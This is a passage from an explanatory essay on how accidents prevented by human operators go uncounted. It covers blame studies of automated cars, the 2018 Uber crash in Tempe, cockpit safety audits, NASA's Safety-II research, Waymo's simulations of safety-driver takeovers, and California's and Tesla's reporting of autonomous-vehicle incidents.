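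These results are compatible if people blame a machine less when a human also made a mistake. Franklin and colleagues' participants judged one driver at a time, so they had nobody else to blame. Liu and Du's cars had a human on board, but only the human or the machine was at fault in each crash. In the missed interventions, both were at fault in the same crash, and readers blamed the human more. The second experiment by Awad and colleagues fits this explanation. Participants gave a fully automated car that failed to swerve a rating of 75.6, but gave a car that made the same mistake under a human's supervision 59.5. The explanation doesn't resolve why Liu and Du found a reliable difference between human and machine when only one of them was at fault, while Awad and colleagues did not.

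None of these experiments included a driver who took over in time. They measured blame after a death, so they do not show how much credit people would give a driver or a machine for preventing one.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the moral and legal blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's evidence comes from case histories, including the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

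The blame experiments give a rough idea of how much blame an operator takes from the machine. The first experiment by Awad and colleagues included a car with two machine drivers, each of which received a blame rating of 68 after a missed intervention. Replacing one of them with a human lowered the remaining machine's rating to 57 if it was the primary driver and 53 if it was the secondary driver, although it had behaved the same way. The human's presence thus reduced the machine's blame by about a sixth to a fifth. This supports Elish's claim that blame shifts toward the human, but most of it stayed with the machine. When the machine alone was at fault, people blamed it and not the human beside it. The effect could be stronger in real cases, because participants in an online survey have no stake in the result, unlike a company facing a lawsuit.

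### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the crash from 48 investigation documents, company papers and news reports.

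The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it lost the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second because Uber had added a delay to reduce braking for false alarms. It sounded an alarm only in the last 0.2 seconds. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard when a crash was imminent, because Uber expected the operator to do that. Volvo's emergency braking was off while the system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

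Vasquez looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show, though she said she had been using a work messaging app. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had no system for checking whether operators were paying attention.

The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of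 probation.

Marc Green, the critic of the 94% figure, objects to this ranking of causes. In *Death By Uber 4*, he points out that Vasquez had completed the same route 72 times, and that the board itself describes how people lose vigilance when they watch a reliable machine. In his view, Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the death than Vasquez did. He thinks the board uses "probable cause" for the event closest in time to the crash, much as road safety researchers assign a critical reason. He also doubts that every normal driver would have avoided the collision, and puts much of the responsibility on Herzberg.

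Green is right that the last cause in a chain of events is not necessarily the most important one. But Vasquez's inattention was still a failure, because her task was to watch the road. The machine also had a late chance to avoid the collision. According to Macrae, police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only 2.1 feet further to clear the car. That takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace, and hard braking from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have delayed the car by roughly that much. In the terms of the blame experiments, both drivers, Vasquez and the machine, missed an intervention. The legal outcome fits Elish's description better than the board's report does, because the report set out Uber's failures in detail.

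Uber's cars had driven this circuit about 50,000 times, and operators regularly encountered jaywalking pedestrians during testing. Macrae calls the public analysis of the fatal encounter one of the most detailed of any autonomous system failure, but the encounters that ended safely received no comparable analysis.

### Trained investigators

The biases that appear in vignette studies may not explain the finding against Vasquez. Most participants in those studies were students or members of the public, and the board may have been following its own convention about causes.

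For an experiment reported in *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) recruited 212 people through social media: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety or incident investigation. Each participant read about three hospital incidents (a fall, a problem with an X-ray and a wrong dose) and what an investigation had found. The researchers kept the events and findings the same but varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died.

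On a five-point scale, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death. The perceived importance of investigating rose more, from 4.09 to 4.73. Participants thought the incident equally avoidable in all versions. The share who chose at least one punitive recommendation rose from 19% to 29%. Among the experts, the number rose from six to ten out of 41, too few people to measure the effect precisely. Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the bias without removing it.

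The ratings of how important it is to investigate an error bear most directly on why prevented accidents are missing from the record. If the same error seems less worth investigating when the patient is unharmed, an organisation with limited staff will tend to investigate the harmful cases and leave the others. Participants still rated the importance of investigating harmless incidents above 4 out of 5.

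These experts answered a questionnaire about an investigation someone else had done. A working investigator also decides whom to interview, which data to request and when to stop looking, and bias could affect any of those decisions without appearing in a vignette study. Colleagues, written standards and months of work might correct an investigator's first impression or entrench it. Researchers could test this directly by giving several teams of investigators the same recordings and maintenance logs, telling some that the flight crashed and others that it landed, and comparing the evidence they request and the conclusions they reach.

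## Observing flights and shifts in which nothing went wrong

Vignettes test how people judge an event somebody has already described. Much of what operators do is never described, so some researchers watch ordinary work instead.

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event". People keep problems under control by constantly making small adjustments, and because the result is always the same, there is nothing to notice. Weick added that people often don't know how many mistakes they could have made but didn't, so they have only a rough idea of what keeps them safe.

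Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, later contrasted two views of safety, a distinction that Holbrook and colleagues adopted for NASA. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. People are a liability, and the remedy is to find the causes of failures and remove them. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right. People are an asset because they adjust their work to fill the gaps that written procedures always leave. One practical difference is that a Safety-I analyst has nothing to measure in a year without accidents.

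Practice can differ from procedure. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% stayed within 300 feet of the published altitudes and within a mile of the published arrival route. The tracks alone don't show whether the pilots of the other flights were avoiding storms, following controllers' instructions or flying carelessly, which is a reason to put an observer in the cockpit.

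### An observer in the spare seat

In a line operations safety audit (LOSA), trained observers ride in the cockpit's spare seat on scheduled flights and collect data on conditions and on how the crew performs, according to FAA's *AC 120-90* (2006), the agency's guidance for airlines. The method grew out of work that University of Texas researchers began at Delta Air Lines in 1994, as Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) recount. Observers log three kinds of event:

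- Threats: events that arise outside the flight deck and that the crew must manage on a normal flight, in the definition of ICAO's *AN-Conf/11-WP/39*, a paper from the UN's aviation agency. Bad weather, a confusing clearance and a faulty pump all count.
- Errors: the crew's own mistakes, such as entering the wrong runway in the flight computer.
- Undesired aircraft states: an aircraft that is off its path or speed, or has its flaps or other controls set wrongly.

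Threats are common. In IranAir's first audit, observers recorded at least one threat on 73% of 132 flights and an average of 2.19 per flight, according to Flight Safety Foundation. Half of the threats arose before take-off, during preparation or taxiing. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported that in an audit published by Australia's transport safety bureau, 59% of threats were outside the airline's control and 41% came from its own operations, including maintenance.

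PARC/CAST (2013) contains the largest set of audit results discussed here. It is the report of a US working group on cockpit automation whose members came from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and universities. The group used audit data from 9,155 flights worldwide. Almost 60% of the flights had adverse weather, and only one in ten went as the crew had planned and programmed it.

The audits also recorded what happened when crews did not intervene. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high when it should be settled for landing. Crews landed from 97% of unstable approaches, and all of those landings were safe, though about a tenth exceeded some limit, for instance by touching down slightly long. Crews broke off the other 3% and went around, and 98% of those go-arounds exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Because all the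 landings were safe, few of the go-arounds can have prevented an accident, unless crews went around only in the worst cases. Going around may still be the right rule, since even a small chance of running off the runway can justify it.

The audits allow a rough estimate of how often catching an error in using automation made a difference. Crews caught 52% of these errors before they led to another error or an undesired state. In all, 63% led to neither, so about 11% apparently had no such consequence although nobody caught them. The other 37% did, which is 77% of the uncaught errors. If the caught errors were similar, about three-quarters of the catches prevented a further problem. That share is far higher than for go-arounds, but the problem prevented was usually a wrong altitude or speed, not a crash, and the crews had made the errors themselves.

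### The effect of being watched

The developers of the audits worried that pilots would fly differently in front of an observer, according to Klinect and colleagues. Airlines promise confidentiality to reduce this effect. Observed crews clearly did not hide everything, because they landed from nearly all of their unstable approaches, although airlines generally require a go-around in that situation.

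Observed crews are probably more careful than usual, so audits may undercount errors and overstate how often crews catch them. The size of this effect is unknown, but an airline could measure it by comparing flight-recorder data from observed and unobserved flights on the same routes. The rates for threats such as weather and mechanical faults are more trustworthy, because these threats do not depend on who is watching.

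An observer might also change the outcome. On the first Lion Air flight, a pilot in the spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. An auditor in that seat would almost certainly speak up if the crew missed something deadly, and an accident prevented this way would be little evidence of how an ordinary crew performs.

Observers have had more trouble describing good work than bad. The PARC/CAST working group examined narratives from flights on which observers had rated the crew's handling of automation as either poor or outstanding. Nearly 40% of the outstanding ratings for the period before take-off lacked the detail to show what the crew had done to earn them. In many of the others, observers described crews who had merely followed standard procedures. The group found this worrying because it suggests that observers had come to regard less than full compliance as normal.

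Air traffic control has similar surveys. The Normal Operations Safety Survey also focuses on threats and errors, whereas the Day-to-Day Safety Survey, used in Britain and Ireland, focuses on good habits before anything goes wrong. It covers five habits, including how controllers scan their displays and whether they listen actively to what pilots read back. Holbrook and colleagues consider the Day-to-Day survey promising but narrow.

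### A malfunction on one flight in five

The most quoted audit result is that aircraft malfunctions occur on 20% of normal flights. If the 9,155 flights had been a random sample of the world's flights, the margin of sampling error would be less than one percentage point. But LOSA covers airlines that ask for an audit, and those airlines may differ from the rest.

PARC/CAST reports that malfunctions "were noted to be a threat" on 20% of flights, but it is less certain what that number means. The group defines a threat as something that can make a flight more complex and potentially reduce its safety margins. That could cover anything from an engine failure to a minor fault that the crew discusses at the gate. In their 2019 memorandum, Holbrook and colleagues cite the same report but describe the malfunctions as "requiring flight crew intervention". This rewording is defensible, because crews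 are supposed to manage every threat, but it makes the typical case sound more urgent.

The working group also looked for malfunctions in formal investigations of flight path management events since 1996. Malfunctions were a factor in about four (15%) of 26 accidents and a threat in more than half of 20 major incidents. They were thus no more common in the accidents than on normal flights. Either most malfunctions are harmless or crews deal with them very well, which is the same ambiguity as in Worlds A and B.

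The major incidents are better evidence of saves, because PARC/CAST describes those with malfunctions as cases in which pilots contained the risk. One example is a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that suffered an upset near Perth in August 2005. A software fault let the flight computer and autopilot use data from an accelerometer that the system had already identified as faulty. The aircraft's documentation had no specific instructions for this, so the crew had to rely on general knowledge and skill. At least 11 major incidents involved a malfunction, compared with 26 accidents of all kinds in the sample. The incident count includes only cases that were formally investigated and fell within the group's remit, so the number of saves could be much higher.

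In 1996 an FAA team recommended finding ways to measure errors intercepted and accidents prevented. Seventeen years later the working group still found very few sources that recorded pilots or controllers overcoming a dangerous situation.

### 157,000 interventions for every accident

A much larger ratio of successes to failures comes from a calculation in Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a set of slides that calls it "a thought experiment". Jets made 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents, or one in about 629,000 flights. If pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of flights, and human error plays a part in 80% of accidents, the number of interventions per human-error accident is

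629,000 × 0.20 / 0.80 ≈ 157,000.

The multiplication gives about 126,000 flights with a malfunction for each accident of any kind. Dividing by 0.80 then gives the number for each accident involving human error. In total, the slides compare 310 accidents with 48.8 million flights that had a successful intervention.

NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the magazine of the main North American pilots' union, presents the result as a thought exercise, but concludes that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for each such accident. Waites, in *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*, written for the British pilots' union, describes the figure as a NASA study's estimate, without mentioning the thought exercise. Malfunctions that observers had noted as threats have thus come to be described as actions that kept flights safe.

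The calculation compares unlike things. It counts every flight on which pilots managed a malfunction, including those where doing nothing would have been harmless, but it counts human errors only if they contributed to an accident. Most human errors do not. A ratio of malfunctions managed to errors made would be far smaller than 157,000, and a ratio of accidents prevented to accidents caused requires knowing how many of the interventions were saves:

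| Share of interventions that were saves | Saves, 2007–2016 | Saves per human-error accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 488,000 | 1,572 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 0.16 |

The audit data don't show which row of the table is correct. At the break-even point, one in about 157,000, pilots prevent as many accidents by managing malfunctions as human error contributes to. This threshold is very low, and pilots in today's airliners seem likely to exceed it if the alternative is the same aircraft with nobody to respond to the fault. Waites points out that the calculation leaves out weather, traffic and everything else pilots deal with besides malfunctions. Including those would lower the threshold further.

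However, this comparison favors pilots most when it is made with today's airliners. According to PARC/CAST, the aviation system "is designed to rely on" pilots to reduce risk. If airliners were designed to fly without pilots, designers would have to automate many of the responses now on a crew's checklist, and that automation would prevent some of the accidents that pilots prevent now.

Both unions use the estimate, or the argument behind it, to oppose flying airliners with fewer pilots. But the calculation credits the whole crew with every intervention, so it doesn't measure what the second pilot adds. Measuring that would require knowing how many malfunctions one pilot would mishandle alone but two would not, and how often the second pilot catches the first one's errors. Those numbers could well support keeping two pilots, but they can't be derived from the 157,000 figure.

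### NASA's interviews and flight data

In their 2019 memorandum, Holbrook and colleagues began to describe what pilots and controllers do in routine work. They interviewed 21 airline pilots during breaks between flights at a US airport and asked each to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine work. They also interviewed 12 experienced tower controllers and sorted the answers by four abilities from Hollnagel's work: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning.

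Much of what pilots described happens before there is a fault to correct. They compare the time they need with the time they have, listen to other crews on the shared radio frequency, and decide in advance what would make them divert. Some actions help only other people. For example, a pilot whose aircraft has struck a bird may report it on the shared frequency to warn the aircraft behind. Threat-and-error audits tend to miss such actions because the audits start from a threat that has already appeared.

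Ten of the 12 controllers said they showed "resilient" performance at least once in every session at their position, and nine said that at least once a week they made decisions that no rule specified. These answers are weak evidence of how often controllers prevent harm, because the researchers had just given them a presentation on resilience and few professionals would say that they rarely adapt. The controllers' remarks about reports are more useful. All 12 had filed incident reports, but none had written one that focused on what had gone well.

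The researchers looked for similar behavior in recordings of 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet during descent and 500 that were not. They trained a machine-learning model on part of this sample to recognize conditions that tend to precede the excess speed. They then searched the uneventful flights for moments when the predicted probability of excess speed rose and later fell. On one flight, the probability dropped after the target speed was reset to a lower value. On another, the pilot slowed the descent, which kept the speed from rising further.

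This is probably the study's most useful method, because it searches for catches that nobody reported. The predicted probability needs adjusting for normal traffic, however, since the sample was designed so that half its flights were too fast at 1,000 feet. If only one flight in 100 is normally too fast at that height, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 in the sample corresponds to a real probability of about 8%. Excess speed at 1,000 feet is also only one form of unstable approach, and nearly all unstable approaches in the audits ended in a safe landing. A drop in the score may therefore show that a pilot prevented excess speed, but it seldom shows that the pilot prevented an accident.

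The second analysis looked at how pilots manage their time. Before take-off they must move the rudder and other control surfaces through their full range, but they can choose when. In nearly half of 980 departures from Barcelona, crews did this at the same right-angle turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that pilots wait until they can see the queue and have little navigating left to do. That is plausible, though habit or an airline's instructions could produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that recordings cannot reveal intentions and recommend asking the pilots.

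They also reviewed existing schemes for recording good outcomes. One of these, NASA's reporting system, comes close to separating interventions, possible machine saves and faults that cleared by themselves. Its codes for how an incident was resolved include "FLC Overrode Automation" (FLC means flight crew), "Automation Overrode Flight Crew" and "Equipment Problem Dissipated", which roughly match those three kinds of case. Because the reports are voluntary, counting the codes would not give rates, but it would produce a list of cases of each kind to examine. An international scheme for classifying positive factors also has a category called "Providence", for good outcomes that were due to luck.

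### Reading the narratives by machine

The memorandum recommends using software to find successful actions in written incident reports. Reading them by hand is slow, and NASA's reporting system receives thousands a month. For the audit narratives, at least two experts in the 2013 working group had to agree on a summary of each relevant event before another expert coded it.

In *A Data-Driven Approach to Recognizing and Understanding Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, presented at an international air safety summit, Holbrook (2020) again argued for collecting such data. In 2024 NASA wrote that it was developing machine-learning tools to find patterns across different sets of safety data, and was working with airlines and the pilots' union. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, has an initiative called Learning from All Operations, which the British pilots'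 union has joined. These programs gather evidence, but none has yet produced a count of accidents prevented.

Language models have made reports much less work to read since 2019, but a model can only extract what the reporter wrote down. If controllers leave out their successful actions, better software will mostly find the failures faster. The controllers suggested a simple remedy, a form that guides them through the details of what they did. NASA's system had only four codes for a controller's action, and the controllers proposed 16 more, including "verified pilot intentions" and "cancelled clearance".

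### Objections to Safety-II

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's Safety-I caricatures safety engineering. She says safety engineers analyse hazards before a system enters service and design controls to prevent them, rather than simply waiting for accidents and then looking for a cause. She also objects to defining safety by success. A system can do its job thousands of times while a serious hazard remains, and a flight that diverts to another airport has failed to do its job but may have been safe.

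The history of the audits partly supports her, since researchers were observing normal flights years before anyone spoke of Safety-II. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that some existing methods are proactive, but reply that risk assessments examine what could happen rather than what does happen every day. They treat the two approaches as complementary. They come close to agreeing with her on the definition of safety, because they warn against calling an action good just because the flight ended well. They note that rejecting a take-off is safer in some circumstances and more dangerous in others.

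Dominic Cooper, a specialist in workplace safety, raised a more practical objection in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2022). He found little evidence that applying Safety-II reduces accidents or injuries. NASA's study doesn't resolve this objection because it tested whether researchers could find successful behavior, not whether finding it made anyone safer. Holbrook and colleagues write that how to turn the theory into working tools remains largely an open question.

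Airline accidents may be too rare for such a test. With one fatal accident in 10 million flights, a safety measure could take up to six years to show an effect in the accident statistics, and thousands of other things would have changed by then. That is a reason to run the test elsewhere. Hospitals and building sites have enough injuries for researchers to compare units that study successful work with units that do not, and an airline could check whether the same kind of training reduces unstable approaches.

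## Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

An observer in a cockpit can record what a crew did, but nobody can repeat the flight without the crew's action. Developers of self-driving cars can approximate such a repeat in simulation. During testing, a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when something looks wrong. The car records its motion, what its sensors detected and when the driver took over. For each takeover, engineers can use this record to simulate the software continuing to drive and estimate whether the car would have hit anything.

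Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has published a detailed account of the method. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the company's test driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. Waymo has changed its software many times since, so the results provide little evidence about its current cars.

### Replaying a takeover

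Waymo's engineers worked through each takeover in up to four steps:

1. They gave a simulator the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and let the software drive. They used the version that was in the car that day. A newer version would have been misleading, because Waymo had improved it by studying these same takeovers.
2. They compared the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the paths never overlapped, they counted no contact.
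3. If the paths did overlap, they asked whether the other road user would have reacted. They replaced the recorded path with one from a model of human behavior, in which a person notices the danger after a delay and then brakes or swerves within human limits.
4. If the vehicles still touched, they estimated the risk of injury from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car had hit.

Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with a hypothetical case. A car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the earlier speed. In the replay, the software keeps braking, but the vehicle behind moves as it did in reality, where it never had to slow down, and the two overlap. A real driver would probably have braked, so the overlap alone isn't evidence that they would have collided.

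The engineers sometimes had to judge whether another driver would have reacted at all. In one simulation, set late at night, Waymo's car stopped in its lane and a car traveling the wrong way hit it at 29 mph. The engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. This seems reasonable for someone driving on the wrong side of the road, but an alert driver might have avoided the collision.

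### What the takeovers of 2019 prevented

The study covers 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. It includes every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
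| At least a 10% chance of injury, airbag deployed or expected to | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

A crash record would have left out most of these 47 events. Simulated contacts make up 62% of the total, but two of them were real contacts that followed a takeover. Waymo counted these two as simulated because the simulation predicted a worse impact without the takeover. There were therefore 20 real contacts, and a complete record of contacts would have missed the other 27 events, or 57%. It would have missed a larger share of the more serious events. Of the 17 with a meaningful chance of injury, 13 were simulated, and at least 11 of those involved no real contact.

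Safety drivers could prevent some types of collision more often than others. Simulated contacts made up 14 of the 15 collisions between vehicles on crossing or turning paths and nine of the ten sideswipes, but only two of the 16 rear-end collisions. In nearly all of the rear-end collisions, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car, often while it was waiting at a traffic light, and a safety driver can do little about that. Across all types, the drivers prevented 27 (59%) of the 46 contacts that would otherwise have happened while they were on board. That percentage would change if the cars spent more time at traffic lights, even if the drivers were just as skilled.

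More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so the probability of necessity for an average takeover was below one in a thousand. With 29 simulated contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Waymo counted every time the automated mode was switched off, and only a tiny fraction of these had anything to do with safety, so this frequency doesn't mean that the safety drivers were nervous.

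Another road user broke a rule or made some other error in nearly all of the 47 events, including the eight most severe. In one, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign. The simulated car predicted that the truck would pull out and braked from 44 to 31 mph, but still hit it. Waymo's car was the one turning or changing lanes across another vehicle's path in only six of the simulated contacts.

A takeover can thus prevent an accident even when the machine has done nothing wrong. Without the safety driver, the collision with the tractor-trailer would have happened, and it would have counted as human error because the truck driver ran the stop sign. Most of the 27 prevented contacts would have been recorded the same way, making people look like the weaker part of the system even though the safety driver's absence had allowed the contacts to happen.

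### Google's report of 2015

Google had published similar figures nearly five years earlier, in a report that California required from companies testing self-driving cars. The report covered 424,331 miles on public roads from September 2014 to November 2015. Test drivers took over 69 times for safety reasons. Google's simulations predicted a contact in 13 of those cases, and its car would have been at fault in 10 of the 13.

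By this count 19% of the takeovers were saves, compared with less than 0.1% in Waymo's later study. Most of the difference comes from which takeovers were counted, since Google's 69 were only those made for safety. Either percentage would mislead a reader who did not know which takeovers it covered.

The simulations suggest that the software would have caused ten collisions if safety drivers had not stepped in. The cars' actual accident record looked much better. Fortune (2016) counted 17 accidents, none of which was Google's fault, and remarked that such a record made it easy to believe the company was close to deploying its cars. Someone who had only that record could have concluded that the software never caused collisions.

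Takeover counts can also mislead about whether a system is improving. 4brad's *Google releases detailed intervention rates*, a blog post on the report, put the latest rate at one simulated contact per 74,000 miles, compared with an average of about one per 33,000 over the whole period. Safety takeovers became more frequent over that period, with 29 of the 69 in the last five months. The cars may have been getting safer while their drivers became more cautious or the routes became harder.

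Waymo's 29 simulated contacts in 2019 amount to about one per 210,000 miles, a sixth of Google's average rate. The software had surely improved, but the two rates can't be used to measure by how much, because they come from different roads and different simulation models.

### How far to trust the simulations

Waymo ran these simulations on its own software with its own proprietary models of human behavior, and it had an interest in finding few simulated contacts. Schwall and colleagues invited other researchers to review the events and published diagrams of the most serious ones. Outsiders could judge whether the results were plausible, but they couldn't check them, because a diagram isn't enough to rerun a simulation.

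The models also gave only one response to each situation, although real drivers vary. Suppose that in each of ten takeovers, one driver in ten would have been looking at a phone and braked too late. A model of a typical driver predicts no contacts, but the expected number across the ten takeovers is one. The model can also err in the other direction, by predicting a contact that a quick driver would have avoided. Waymo's researchers acknowledge both possibilities and suggest assigning each event a probability of contact instead of a yes or no.

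Because there were so many takeovers, the contacts that the study missed could matter more than those it wrongly predicted. The study can overstate the number of contacts by 29 at most. But if one in a thousand of the 29,000 or more takeovers it judged harmless would have ended in a contact, it should have counted about twice as many simulated contacts. The real share is probably smaller, since most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, but nobody outside the company can tell.

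Each simulation covers only a few seconds. The method works because a driver has few plausible ways to react in that time. But it leaves out dangers that develop slowly, such as a car that would have got stuck somewhere dangerous a minute later without the takeover. Each simulation also stops at the first impact. Schwall and colleagues justify this with police data from similar roads, where the first impact was at least as severe as any later one in 99% of collisions between vehicles and 95% of fatal ones.

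The results also do not measure how well people in general supervise machines, because Waymo chose safety drivers with good records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness. Uber's operator in Tempe had no such monitoring. None of the 47 events was likely to cause severe injuries, but 6.1 million miles is too short a distance to estimate how often severe crashes happen.

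### A takeover that caused a collision

On the morning of 19 October 2018, a Waymo car was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. A car to its left began to move into its lane to get around a truck. The safety driver took over and steered right. A motorcyclist traveling at about 28 mph had just moved into the right lane to pass, and hit the rear corner of Waymo's car. The rider went to the hospital with injuries. Waymo wrote in its *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), filed with the state, that the driver took control "out of an abundance of caution".

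According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a blog post by its chief executive, the software had been tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle. In the company's simulation, the self-driving car slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody. If the simulation is right, the safety driver caused an accident that the software would have avoided. The formula for the probability of necessity under monotonicity assumes that such cases don't occur.

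Waymo had an obvious interest in this conclusion and did not publish the simulation. The result is still believable, because a car that stays in the middle lane leaves the right lane free for the motorcycle. It would also be inconsistent to accept Waymo's simulations when they indicate that safety drivers prevented 27 contacts but reject them when they indicate that a driver caused one. A fair estimate of what safety drivers contribute would subtract the contacts they cause from those they prevent. The 2020 study does not separately count contacts caused by a takeover.

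The report to the state classifies the collision under "conventional mode", meaning that a human was driving. If the simulation is correct, that category is right. But the same rule would also put a crash in that category if the software had steered toward a wall and the driver had grabbed the wheel too late.

The length of the reporting window before a crash therefore affects who gets the blame. Tesla counts a crash as involving its driver-assistance software only if the software was active in the last five seconds before it, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, the crash counts under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's. A longer window will include more crashes in which the software played no part, but a regulator can exclude those later, whereas it can't assess crashes that were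 never reported to it.

### California's new rules on takeovers

California has now dropped the takeover reports that Google's figures came from. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had also opposed expanding the reports. Schwall and colleagues had described California's old definition as covering only certain takeovers relevant to safety, so companies and the department may not have agreed on what belonged in the reports.

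Under the rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company testing with a safety driver must report each takeover made in response to a system failure. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when its performance is "degraded or inhibited". Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies testing without anyone at the wheel instead report vehicles that get stuck.

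This definition will probably exclude many takeovers that prevented accidents. In most of Waymo's simulated contacts, another road user made a mistake, and the software may have been working as designed. If a safety driver swerves to avoid a truck that has run a stop sign, and nothing in the car has malfunctioned, the company seems to have no duty to report the takeover. But the reporting form lists "actions of other road users" as a cause, so some of these cases may still appear. The precautionary takeover in Mountain View would not have counted as a system failure, though the company would have had to report the collision.

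Companies must report every such failure "irrespective of the results of simulations". This is sensible, because otherwise a company could leave out any failure that its own model predicted would end harmlessly. But the form, California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, has spaces only for the permit, time, place and causes, not for what would probably have happened without the takeover. The reports will therefore show how often the technology fails during testing, but not how many accidents safety drivers prevent.

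The department may also request sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a failure and the braking and steering commands that the software issued. Outside experts could use this data to check parts of a company's simulation, but they would also need the company's software for a full replay. The rules also require reports of sudden hard braking by the software on faster roads, including how far away the trigger was and how quickly the car was approaching it. These reports will include both accidents that the software prevented and false alarms.

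The rules may not last in their current form. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Teamsters union in California has promised to challenge them in court and that state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

### What Tesla has disclosed

California's rules do not apply in Austin, Texas, where Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in June 2025 with an employee in the car as a safety monitor. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, complained in March that Tesla had not disclosed how many miles the cars drove each month or how often the monitors intervened. The company had also blacked out the descriptions of its crashes in the federal data.

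Electrek estimated that the cars crashed once every 57,000 miles, about nine times as often as an average human driver, or about four times as often if the human figure includes minor collisions. Both comparisons are rough, because the mileage is an estimate and most of the crashes were minor. The crash rate also reflects the car and the monitor together. Electrek assumes that the monitors were preventing worse outcomes. If so, the software alone would have done worse, but nobody can say how much worse without data on interventions.

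In May 2026 Tesla made the descriptions public. According to Electrek, they cover 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor present. The average speed was 5.9 mph, according to EVWire's compilation, and in one case another car ran into the back of a Tesla that was waiting to turn left. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. Those two, like the Mountain View collision, show that a person who takes control can also crash.

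The descriptions help in judging the 17 crashes, but they can't show how many others the monitors prevented. Waymo's safety drivers prevented 27 contacts in 2019, while the cars they supervised had 19 real ones. The same ratio would give about 24 prevented contacts for Tesla, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio with different software, streets and monitors. Tesla could provide a better number by publishing the interventions along with simulations of what would have happened without them.

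### The Hudson River landing

Accident investigators also use simulators to test what a crew could have done differently. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Investigators used simulators to test whether he could have reached a runway.

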